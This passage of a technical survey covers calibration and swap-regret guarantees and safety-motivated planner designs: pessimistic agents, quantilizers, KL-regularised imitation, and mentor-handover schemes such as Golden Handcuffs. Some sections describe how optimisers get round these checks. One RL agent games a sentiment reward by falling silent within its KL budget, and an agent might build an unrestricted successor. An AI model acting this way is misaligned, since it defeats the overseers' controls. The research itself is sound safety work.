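But these are averages over a population, and Zhao and colleagues warn that a hospital can't use them to promise any individual patient a low expected loss. A forecaster who gives every patient the population's overall frequencies also passes the test. In the approximate version, the permitted error is multiplied by the size of the loss function. If the tolerance is 0.001 and the largest possible loss is a million units, the predicted average loss per decision may be off by 1,000 units or more. The problem of coverage also returns if a planner changes the population by choosing which cases arise.

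### Guarantees for every user at once

Other results do not assume a fixed population and allow any sequence of outcomes. They limit regret, which is how much more a user could have gained by following some alternative rule.

The U-calibration error is the largest regret of any user with bounded payoffs, compared with acting every day on the overall frequency of the event. Swap regret uses a more demanding comparison. Rivkin, Deo-Campo Vuong and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Multi-Dimensional Forecasting for Swap Regret*, describe a commuter who looks back at all the days when she took route A and asks whether route B would have been faster on those same days. If aₜ is her action on day t, yₜ the outcome, and u her payoff, her swap regret is

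max over φ of Σ [u(φ(aₜ), yₜ) − u(aₜ, yₜ)],

where φ replaces each action with another wherever it occurred. Forecasts are perfectly calibrated if and only if no user who trusts them has any swap regret.

*Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) gives an example of what U-calibration can miss. A forecaster says 25 per cent before every dry day and 75 per cent before every rainy one, with equal numbers of each. The U-calibration error is zero, because every user does at least as well with these forecasts as with a constant 50 per cent. But a user who acts only when the forecast is at least 90 per cent never acts, even though it rains after every forecast of 75 per cent. Hu and Wu therefore measure how much users would gain if each forecast were replaced by the frequency of rain on the days it was given. This comparison is stricter than swap regret, because it can replace two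 forecasts with different values even if they led to the same action.

The table gives the best known guarantees for total error or regret over T rounds, leaving out constants and logarithms. The last column is for a million rounds and, where relevant, users with four actions.

| Standard | Growth with T | After a million rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration, two outcomes | between T^0.544 and slightly less than T^(2/3) | 1,800 to 10,000 |
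| U-calibration, two outcomes | √T | 1,000 |
| Swap regret, two outcomes | √T | 1,000 |
| Swap regret, three outcomes, k actions | √(kT) | 2,000 |
| Swap regret, d-dimensional forecasts, k actions | d√(kT) | 20,000 for d = 10 |

The range for calibration comes from *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026), and the true rate is still unknown. With many outcomes, full calibration becomes impractical. *High-Dimensional Calibration from Swap Regret* (2025) shows that the number of rounds needed grows at least exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. Users can still have low regret in far fewer rounds. For two outcomes, Hu and Wu obtained the √T regret rate, up to a logarithmic factor, regardless of how many actions the users have.

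Rivkin and colleagues obtained the last two rates. Their forecaster works without any user's payoffs, relying instead on the shape of the set of forecasts that lead a user to the same action. With three outcomes, this set is a polygon, which can be cut into triangles. The forecaster keeps its average error small on every possible triangle, and so on every polygon. The previous bound for three outcomes was of order k·T^(5/8), about 22,000 in the table's example, and its algorithm took exponential time. The bound for more than three outcomes still needs a very slow algorithm, and the forecaster must be given the largest number of actions any user has.

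*Toward Simultaneously Optimal Regret in U-Calibration* (Frongillo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents a single forecaster whose regret is of order √T, up to logarithms, for every bounded payoff, but only log T for smooth ones such as squared error. Earlier algorithms had regret of order √T even for squared error.

A user may also want to check whether a forecaster meets the standard. Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, prove that no measure can both limit the swap regret of everyone who takes the forecasts at face value and shrink to zero on large samples from a calibrated forecaster. This is because, if no two forecasts are exactly equal, each has only one outcome, and a user can always find a better response to it in hindsight. They propose that users round the forecasts before acting, so that each rounded value has many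 outcomes. The paper gives a measure that can then be estimated from a sample with nearly the smallest possible error.

### Why an adversary can't prevent low regret

Many of these guarantees hold even if an opponent who knows the forecaster's method chooses the outcomes, but only if the forecaster randomises. Otherwise, the opponent can make it rain whenever the forecast is 50 per cent or less and keep it dry when the forecast is higher, so the average calibration error is at least one half. If the forecaster draws its forecast at random, the opponent knows the odds of each forecast but has to choose the weather before seeing the draw.

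Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, gives a short proof that randomising is enough.

1. Suppose the forecaster knew the opponent's strategy, which may itself be random. It could calculate each day's chance of rain and round it to one of N values.
2. Rounding would add at most 1/(2N) to the average calibration error. After N³ days, chance variation would add at most another 1/(2N) in expectation.
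3. So every strategy of the opponent has a reply with an expected error of at most 1/N. The minimax theorem for finite games then guarantees a single randomised strategy that does as well against every opponent.

Reaching an expected error of 0.1 takes 1,000 days, and reaching 0.01 takes a million. Hart says that Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra, who first proved that such forecasts exist, received many rejections from journals that said the result "cannot be true".

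The forecaster doesn't have to foresee anything to achieve this. If the opponent decides the weather by tossing a coin, a forecast of 50 per cent every day is calibrated, and no user could have done better by interpreting it differently. The theorem limits how much users could gain by reinterpreting a long series of forecasts, but it does not establish whether the forecast for next Tuesday is right.

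### A decisive day among ten thousand

Suppose a harbour master opens or closes a harbour each morning according to a storm forecast. The right decision is worth 1 unit and the wrong one nothing. Over 10,000 days, the forecaster announces 9,000 calm days and 1,000 stormy ones, and is wrong only once, calling a stormy day calm. The harbour master's swap regret is zero. Closing the harbour on all 9,000 days forecast as calm would have earned 1 unit instead of 8,999.

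Now suppose the right decision on the misjudged day was worth 10,000 units, because the whole fishing fleet was waiting to leave. The forecasts and their calibration error are the same, but the harbour master loses 10,000 of the 19,999 units available. Closing the harbour on all 9,000 supposedly calm days would have earned 10,000 units instead of 8,999, so the swap regret in these units is 1,001. That is about a tenth of the loss, because regret compares the harbour master with someone who treats all 9,000 days alike, not with someone who knew about the storm.

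Like Hutter's loss bound, a regret bound grows with the largest stake. With payoffs up to 10,000, a bound of √T becomes 10,000 · √T, which over 10,000 days comes to a million units, about 50 times everything at stake. A better algorithm can't remove the dependence on large stakes. *Scale-Free Online Learning* (2016) proves that for decisions with linear losses, an opponent can force any learner to a regret of at least

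(D / √8) · √(Σ sₜ²),

where D is the width of the set of possible decisions and sₜ is the size of the loss on day t. With D = 1 and 10,000 days of size 1, this is about 35 units. If one of those days has size 10,000 instead, it is about 3,500, nearly all of it due to that day.

Regret also leaves out how an action affects later outcomes. The commuter compares routes in the traffic that occurred, although her choice might have changed the traffic on later days. A captain who sinks the only ferry on the first day has no regret on any later day, just as an agent in a trap counted as acting optimally. The total regret therefore leaves out ten years of lost income. A planner whose actions have lasting effects needs more than low regret of this kind.

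### What would be enough for a single choice

For one irreversible choice, the user needs to know how accurate the forecast behind that choice is. One sufficient condition is a uniform error bound, which limits the error in each option's predicted value at every history the planner might reach. As with the simulation lemma, the planner then loses at most twice the bound, whatever caused the errors.

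Data alone can't provide such a bound. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) discusses this for prediction intervals, which are ranges meant to contain the true value with a stated probability. A method can guarantee 90 per cent success on average over patients without any assumptions about them. But it could meet that target by being right for nine tenths of the patients and always wrong for a particular tenth. Without assumptions, no method can guarantee 90 per cent success for each individual patient unless its intervals are too wide to be useful.

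With strong assumptions, a bound for every round is possible. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the usual guarantees for learning agents allow an arbitrarily bad choice in any one round, however late. They study agents that repeatedly choose among K options whose average rewards never change. An agent that discards options once the data show them to be worse satisfies, with probability 1 − δ, a bound of order

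√(K · log(Kt/δ) / t)

on its expected loss in every round t at once. For two options and δ = 0.01, leaving out the constant, this is about 0.05 after 10,000 rounds and 0.001 after some 46 million. They obtain a similar guarantee for environments with finitely many states that restart after each episode. The agent has to try the bad options first, though, so the method can't be used where one trial could be fatal. It also assumes that the options behave the same way in every round, which rules out an opponent who waits for the decisive one.

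A second condition limits the ratio between the true probability of a disaster and its forecast probability. If the true probability is never more than c times the forecast, then the true expected harm is at most c times the forecast harm. An exact Bayesian mixture ξ that contains the true environment μ meets this condition. The algebra is that of the classical guarantee, with μ's current weight in place of its prior weight. For a disaster A after a history h,

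μ(A | h) ≤ ξ(A | h) / w(μ | h).

If the true environment currently has a weight of one in 100, a forecast risk of one in 100 million guarantees a true risk of at most one in a million. But the user doesn't know which hypothesis is true, so they can't look up its weight. If malign hypotheses outweigh it by 2¹⁵⁰ to one, as in the invented bit count, the bound is useless. A trained predictor that gives an unseen event zero probability offers no such bound. A forecaster could guarantee a ratio of at most 10,000 by never forecasting a risk below one in 10,000, but then a user who requires a risk of one in a million or less would never act. The condition also protects only against underestimated risks. It would not correct the agent that never touches the better lever, which overestimates the danger.

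The user needs less precision if the decision has a margin larger than the possible error. Hu and Wu describe someone who takes an umbrella when the chance of rain is at least 50 per cent. If the forecasts are 40 and 60 per cent and the true frequencies are 20 and 80, the person loses nothing, because each forecast is on the same side of 50 per cent as the true frequency. If each option's estimated value is off by at most e and the option with the highest estimate leads by more than 2e, that option is the best. To know whether the lead is large enough, the user still needs an error bound for that particular history.

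When one outcome is far worse than the others, a bound on absolute error may be too loose for any forecast to justify acting. Suppose an action gains 1 unit if it succeeds and loses a million if it fails. It is worth taking only if the chance of failure is below about one in a million. If forecasts can be off by 0.001, even a forecast of zero leaves a possible risk of one in 1,000. If the bound is instead on the ratio, so that the true chance of failure is at most 100 times the forecast, a forecast below one in 100 million is enough.

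## Can a planner be designed to withstand errors in its prior?

A user who can't bound the error in a forecast that decides which plan is chosen can still change how the planner uses its forecasts. Instead of always picking the plan with the highest expected value, the planner could give more weight to bad cases, search less hard, or let someone else decide in situations beyond its competence. A theorem supports each change, but it depends on the planner getting something right.

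### Judging a plan by its worst plausible model

A pessimistic planner keeps a set of plausible models, scores each plan by the lowest value any of them gives it, and picks the plan with the highest score. In the example with 20 switches, suppose the set contains both the faulty predictor and an accurate one. The planner then scores the overrated setting at 0.25 and every other setting at 0.5, so it avoids the overrated one.

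If the true environment is in the set, the lowest value can't exceed the true value for any plan. Let V be a plan's true value, V̂ its lowest value in the set, π̂ the plan the planner picks, and π any rival plan. Then

V(π) − V(π̂) ≤ V(π) − V̂(π̂) ≤ V(π) − V̂(π).

The right-hand inequality holds because the planner picks the plan with the highest V̂. The chosen plan is therefore worse than a rival plan by at most the amount by which the set underestimates the rival's value, and overestimates do no harm, whatever their cause.

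Uehara and Sun (2021), in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, apply this argument to learning from a fixed set of data. Their planner finds the model that fits the data best and keeps every candidate whose predictions are close to that model's on average over the data. With N candidate models, n data points and a discount factor γ, the shortfall against a rival is, with probability 1 − δ, at most of order

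√(C · ln(N/δ) / n) / (1 − γ)².

Here C is no larger than the coverage ratio for the rival. An ordinary planner's guarantee also requires good coverage of the plan it chooses, which nobody can check in advance. For 1,000 models, 10 million data points, γ = 0.9, δ = 0.01 and C = 10, the bound is about 0.34 (leaving out a constant), out of a possible total reward of 10.

The guarantee fails if the true model is not among the candidates. It also doesn't apply to comparisons with a rival plan that the data don't cover, so a pessimistic planner may keep to a mediocre safe action forever. Searching over plans and models together is also computationally hard. Uehara and Sun offer a more practical method that samples models according to their current weights, but its guarantee holds only on average over the prior.

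Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, design a pessimistic agent that learns as it acts. It keeps its hypotheses in order of current weight, heaviest first, until their combined weight exceeds a fraction β of the total, such as 95 per cent. Because pessimism discourages trying anything new, the agent has a mentor, a person or a trusted policy that can choose actions for it. It asks the mentor when the mentor would do much better than the agent's own worst-case value, as estimated with hypotheses drawn at random according to their current weights, or when every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

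With probability one, this agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, and its chance of asking for help falls to zero. It can also outperform the mentor. If the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth ½, the agent comes to favour the better action, however close β is to 1.

The safety guarantee covers events that have never happened before. Let E be an event that a program can recognise within the time and memory limits of the hypothesis class. The probability that the agent ever causes E before the mentor has done so is at most

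(1 − β) / w_E,

where w_E is the prior weight of a hypothesis that copies the true environment until E happens and then gives no reward for ever. This is the punishing environment of the dogmatic prior, now in a useful role. Until E happens, no observation counts against the hypothesis, so a large enough set always includes it, and any plan that starts by causing E has a worst-case value of zero. Nobody has to define E in advance or recognise it as a disaster.

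But w_E is only a fraction of the true environment's weight. Suppose the mentor has acted alone for a while, the true environment has reached a weight of one half, and the check for E adds 20 bits to its program. Then w_E is 2⁻²¹, and keeping the risk below one per cent requires 1 − β to be below about five in a billion. If malign hypotheses outweighed the truth by 2¹⁵⁰ to one, as in the invented bit count, the set could consist entirely of malign hypotheses unless 1 − β were smaller than 2⁻¹⁵⁰. Raising β enlarges the set, which makes it more likely that some hypothesis in it predicts ruin for every plan, and the agent then keeps asking the mentor. Cohen and Hutter also mention experiments by Gaskett in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good. Their agent is tractable only for very simple hypothesis classes.

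### Sets of distributions as hypotheses

Economists use a similar rule for people who can't settle on a single prior. Such a person considers a set of priors and chooses the act whose lowest expected utility across the set is highest.

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy developed with collaborators, builds such sets into the hypotheses themselves. An ordinary hypothesis has to assign a probability to everything the agent might observe, but an infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe the tides in a harbour and leave the wind unspecified. It consists of every distribution in which the tides behave as described, and the planner values a policy by its worst case among them. Some hypothesis still has to be right about the tides, but none has to match the true environment completely, so the wind can be too complicated for any of them to describe. However, the planner is guaranteed only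 what it could achieve if it knew the tides and faced the worst possible wind, even if the wind is nearly always mild.

Whether a Bayesian should end up reasoning this way is unsettled. *Take over my project*, a post on the forum LessWrong, conjectures that worst-case thinking suits a planner that expresses its ignorance through a universal prior. More speculatively, it suggests that this may justify a form of infra-Bayesianism for reasoners with limited computing power. The author abandoned the work and invited someone else to take it over.

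Even when its hypotheses are sets, a planner must take seriously at least one set that contains the truth. Otherwise, the worst case it considers may be better than what actually happens.

### Searching less hard

A planner-selected error does harm because the planner searches so thoroughly for high predicted value. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer limits that search. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Taylor's work, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a program that has to make money on the stock market and might cause a crash because its goal doesn't penalize one.

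A quantilizer starts from a trusted base distribution over plans, such as those a careful human trader might choose. It ranks the plans by predicted utility, keeps the highest-ranked plans that together make up a fraction q of the base probability, and draws one at random according to their base probabilities. It imitates the trader at q = 1 and approaches a maximiser over the plans the trader might choose as q approaches zero.

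No plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. So for any kind of harm, including harm that nobody thought to write into the utility function,

expected harm ≤ (1/q) · expected harm under the base.

If the trader has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a crash and q is 0.01, the quantilizer's chance is at most one in 10,000. It reaches that figure if every plan that causes a crash is in the top hundredth.

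In the example with 20 switches, a quantilizer with random settings as its base and q = 0.01 picks the overrated setting about once in 10,486 runs. Its expected loss is therefore about 0.00002, compared with 0.25 for the ordinary planner.

The same factor of 1/q limits the benefits. If the trader would find a brilliant plan once in a million attempts, the quantilizer would find it at most once in 10,000. The quantilizer also has to draw whole plans, because the factors multiply if it draws each step separately. With q = 0.01 at each of ten steps, it could make some plans up to 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, times as likely as they are for the trader. How to train a quantilizer is an open problem, according to a comment in Forethought's newsletter.

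The bound also depends entirely on the base. Suppose the base is a learned model of the trader, and in one decisive situation it gives a ruinous trade a probability of 0.01 when the trader's own probability is one in a million. If that trade also has the highest predicted utility, it fills the whole top hundredth and the quantilizer makes it every time. The theorem still holds, because it only limits the trade's probability to 0.01/0.01, which is 1, but the trader's caution no longer protects anyone. An adversary who could introduce one small error would choose this one, because it makes the ruinous trade certain while adding only about 0.015 bits to the model's expected log loss in that situation.

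### Staying close to an imitator

Developers of language models use a softer version of the same idea. They use reinforcement learning to train a model for high reward, with a penalty for departing from a base model that predicts human text. The penalty is KL(new ‖ base), the average of log₂(new(x) / base(x)) over outputs x sampled from the new model, where new(x) and base(x) are the probabilities the two models assign to x.

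A quantilizer with q = 0.01 always has a KL divergence from its base of at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. But limiting a policy's KL divergence to 6.6 bits doesn't provide the quantilizer's guarantee. KL divergence is an average, so a policy within that limit can still raise the probability of a single outcome from one in a million to about 38 per cent.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, identify a further problem when the base is a Bayesian imitator, a mixture that predicts what a trusted person would do. A new policy can be close to a good imitator without being close to the person. Suppose the person never presses a certain button, the imitator gives pressing it a probability of one in 1,000, and the new policy presses it at that rate. Training keeps KL(person ‖ imitator) small, and here it is about 0.0014 bits. KL(new ‖ imitator) is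 zero, but KL(new ‖ person) is infinite because the new policy does something the person never does.

Their main theorem shows how far a reward-seeking agent can take this after something happens for the first time.

1. Take any hypothesis in the imitator about how the person behaves.
2. Form a variant that makes the same predictions until a new event E, and from then on predicts actions that earn nearly the highest possible utility.
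3. Count the extra program length, Δ bits. It has to cover a definition of the utility function, a test for E, a search over plans and a target value for the search.
4. Until E happens, the data can't distinguish the variants from the originals. The variants therefore keep a share of the mixture of at least about 2^−Δ, however much data the imitator has seen.
5. After E, a policy that acts as the variants predict departs from the imitator by at most about Δ bits in total, however long it continues.

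If Δ is 30, a lifetime allowance of 30 bits permits nearly optimal pursuit of the reward after E, even if the person would never act that way. This is dangerous if near-maximal reward requires harmful behaviour, which Cohen and colleagues consider likely because designers can't specify a reward perfectly. More demonstrations help only when they include simple events that had not happened before, so that the simplest event still to come is more complex. That complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

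The experimenters looked for a similar effect in a real language model, the openly available Mixtral. Mixtral played a student, and an agent with Mixtral as its base learned to play the teacher. A sentiment classifier scored how positive the student's replies were, from 0 to 1, and the agent received this score as its reward. An empty reply scored 0.5. The experimenters fixed the total KL allowance for each conversation at about 14 or 29 bits.

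With a KL allowance of 29 bits, the agent learned to say nothing, which led the student to say nothing too. It also switched from double to single line spacing, to fit more neutral replies into the conversation. It used much of its allowance on the first few silences, after which further silence was more likely under the base model. With 14 bits, the agent fell silent less reliably. GPT-3.5 judged the base model's teaching better in 89 per cent of comparisons with the 29-bit agent and in 85 per cent with the 14-bit agent. Longer conversations with the same total allowance had at least as large a share of empty messages, so a small average KL per word can be misleading.

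An allowance of 14 bits can make a pattern about 22,000 times as likely. Cohen and colleagues could not inspect the training data, but they doubt that even one in 22,000 of its conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence. From this guess, they infer that the agent is further from real teachers than from the model of them. The experiment shows that an optimiser can push an imitator into a simple, unusual pattern within a small allowance. It doesn't test the full theorem, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to being optimal. The evidence also comes from only six trained agents, after the researchers discarded a seventh that had learned too little.

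Their remedy is to make the imitator pessimistic. It assigns each action the lowest probability given by any plausible model of the person. If three models give a ruinous action probabilities of 0, 0.01 and 0.02, the imitator gives it 0. The probabilities then add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks for help. If the set of plausible models contains the true model of the person, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would, so a policy that stays within b bits of the imitator also stays within b bits of the person. With probability 1 − δ, the set always contains the true model if its threshold for including models is below δ times the true model's prior weight. The other pessimistic designs also rely on this assumption.

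Cohen, Hutter and Nanda had already studied this imitator in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). They show that its total KL divergence from the person over t steps grows no faster than t^(2/3), so the average per step shrinks to zero. They also show that if its probability of asking for help is cubed at each step, the sum over all time is finite, so requests become rare. However, some situations may leave an agent with no permitted action except asking, and nobody knows how to approximate the imitator well enough to test it on a language model.

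### Handing over to a mentor

A later design, from Ebtekar and Cohen's *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026), maximises expected reward most of the time and does not have to imitate anyone. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent uses a universal prior that also allows rewards as low as −L, where L is a large number the designer chooses. Once the agent has learned to expect rewards near 1, a new scheme can add little to its reward but could, under the prior, bring it as low as −L.

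The agent follows its best plan as long as the plan's predicted value, a discounted average of future rewards, is above −1. If the value is −1 or lower, a mentor chooses the next action. At step t, the agent also has a probability of t^(−1/3) of handing control to a mentor for a longer stretch, so that it can learn from what the mentors do.

To see when the value falls that low, let p be the agent's probability that every reward from now on will be −L. The best plan is worth at most

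(1 − p) · 1 − p · L = 1 − (L + 1) · p,

which is −1 or less once p reaches 2/(L + 1). With L = 999, a probability of 0.002 is enough.

The universal prior supplies that probability whenever something simple happens for the first time. For every environment, it contains copies that behave identically until some short program, reading the history, halts, and that then pay −L for ever. A program such as "halt when someone first opens the valve" is short, so the copies that use it have a substantial share of the weight when the valve opens. Let K(E) be the length of the shortest program that recognises an event E. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if

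L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C),

where C is a constant, the agent's own planning never causes E before a mentor has. The guarantee applies to all sufficiently simple events at once, and the designer doesn't have to list them.

This guarantee also doesn't depend on the weight of the true environment, unlike the one for Cohen and Hutter's pessimist. The prior contains punishing copies of both malign and honest hypotheses, so the mixture would give −L the necessary probability even if malign hypotheses dominated it. The guarantee protects only against simple actions that are new. A malign hypothesis could still lead the planner to take a familiar kind of action, such as sending an email, whose harm lies in details that take a long program to recognise.

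The agent's performance does depend on the true environment's weight w. The expected number of times that a low predicted value forces the agent to hand over is at most

L · ln(1/w) / (1 − γ).

If K(E) + C is 20, L has to be about a million. In the 100-bit environment with γ = 0.99, the limit is then about seven billion handovers, and each extra bit in the description of E doubles that limit. Because the total is finite, the share of steps that are handovers approaches zero, but the agent may need its mentor for a very long time.

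Ebtekar and Cohen also prove that the agent does at least about as well as its best mentor in all but roughly T^(2/3) of the first T steps as T grows. The constants in the finite-time version of this result grow with L². With the same numbers and a single mentor, the bound guarantees nothing until the agent has taken more than 10⁴³ steps. A real agent might learn much faster than the bound guarantees, but there are no experiments, and the ideal agent is uncomputable.

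Other drawbacks come from the design itself. The rule doesn't distinguish good novelty from bad, so it also blocks good outcomes that are simple to describe and that no mentor can achieve. The mentors have to avoid disasters even when they take over in the middle of something the agent started. Ebtekar and Cohen add that the agent might build a successor without the same restrictions, which a mentor could be unable to stop.

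### When the agent only approximates the ideal

Any working version would use a learned predictor in place of the universal prior, so it might hand over at the wrong moments. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* works out how much room for error this leaves, in a simplified setting with a fixed number of steps. Suppose that, for every policy under consideration, the learned predictor's probability of any event differs from the ideal mixture's by at most b. Returns range from −L to 1, so the predicted value of the best policy is off by at most (L + 1) · b. If the planner's search may also fall short of the best predicted value by up to ζ, the two agents make the same decision about handing over whenever the ideal value is further from the threshold than

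(L + 1) · b + ζ.

If the designer raises the threshold by (L + 1) · b, the agent is sure to hand over whenever the ideal agent would. With L = 999 and b = 0.0005, the threshold rises from −1 to −0.5. But if b reaches 2/(L + 1), the threshold rises to 1, the highest possible value, and the agent always hands over.

If L is about a million, b must stay below about two in a million. Suwandi's bound guarantees this only if the training gap is below about 10⁻¹¹ bits, even when the training data came from exactly the policies the agent considers. After a history that occurs once in a million training runs, the gap must be a million times smaller for the guarantee to hold. A larger L makes the ideal agent more cautious about novelty, but its threshold becomes harder to reproduce.

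An approximate agent can still be unsafe even if it reproduces the threshold decisions perfectly. Suwandi shows this with his earlier two-lever example. The ideal agent breaks a tie by pulling the left-hand lever, but a tiny prediction error makes the approximate agent pull the right-hand one. Both agents value their choice at about one half, so if the threshold for handing over is zero, neither calls the mentor. In the environment where the left-hand lever gives the reward, the ideal agent never fails and the approximate agent always does, however small the training gap.

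The results are reversed in the other environment, so the ideal agent succeeds only because of a lucky tie-break. Suwandi does not present the example as a counterexample to Golden Handcuffs, whose guarantee rests on its own assumptions. But an approximate version of Golden Handcuffs would need a separate guarantee for what the agent does between handovers. Raising the threshold slightly would not provide that guarantee, because both agents' predicted values in this example are far above the threshold.
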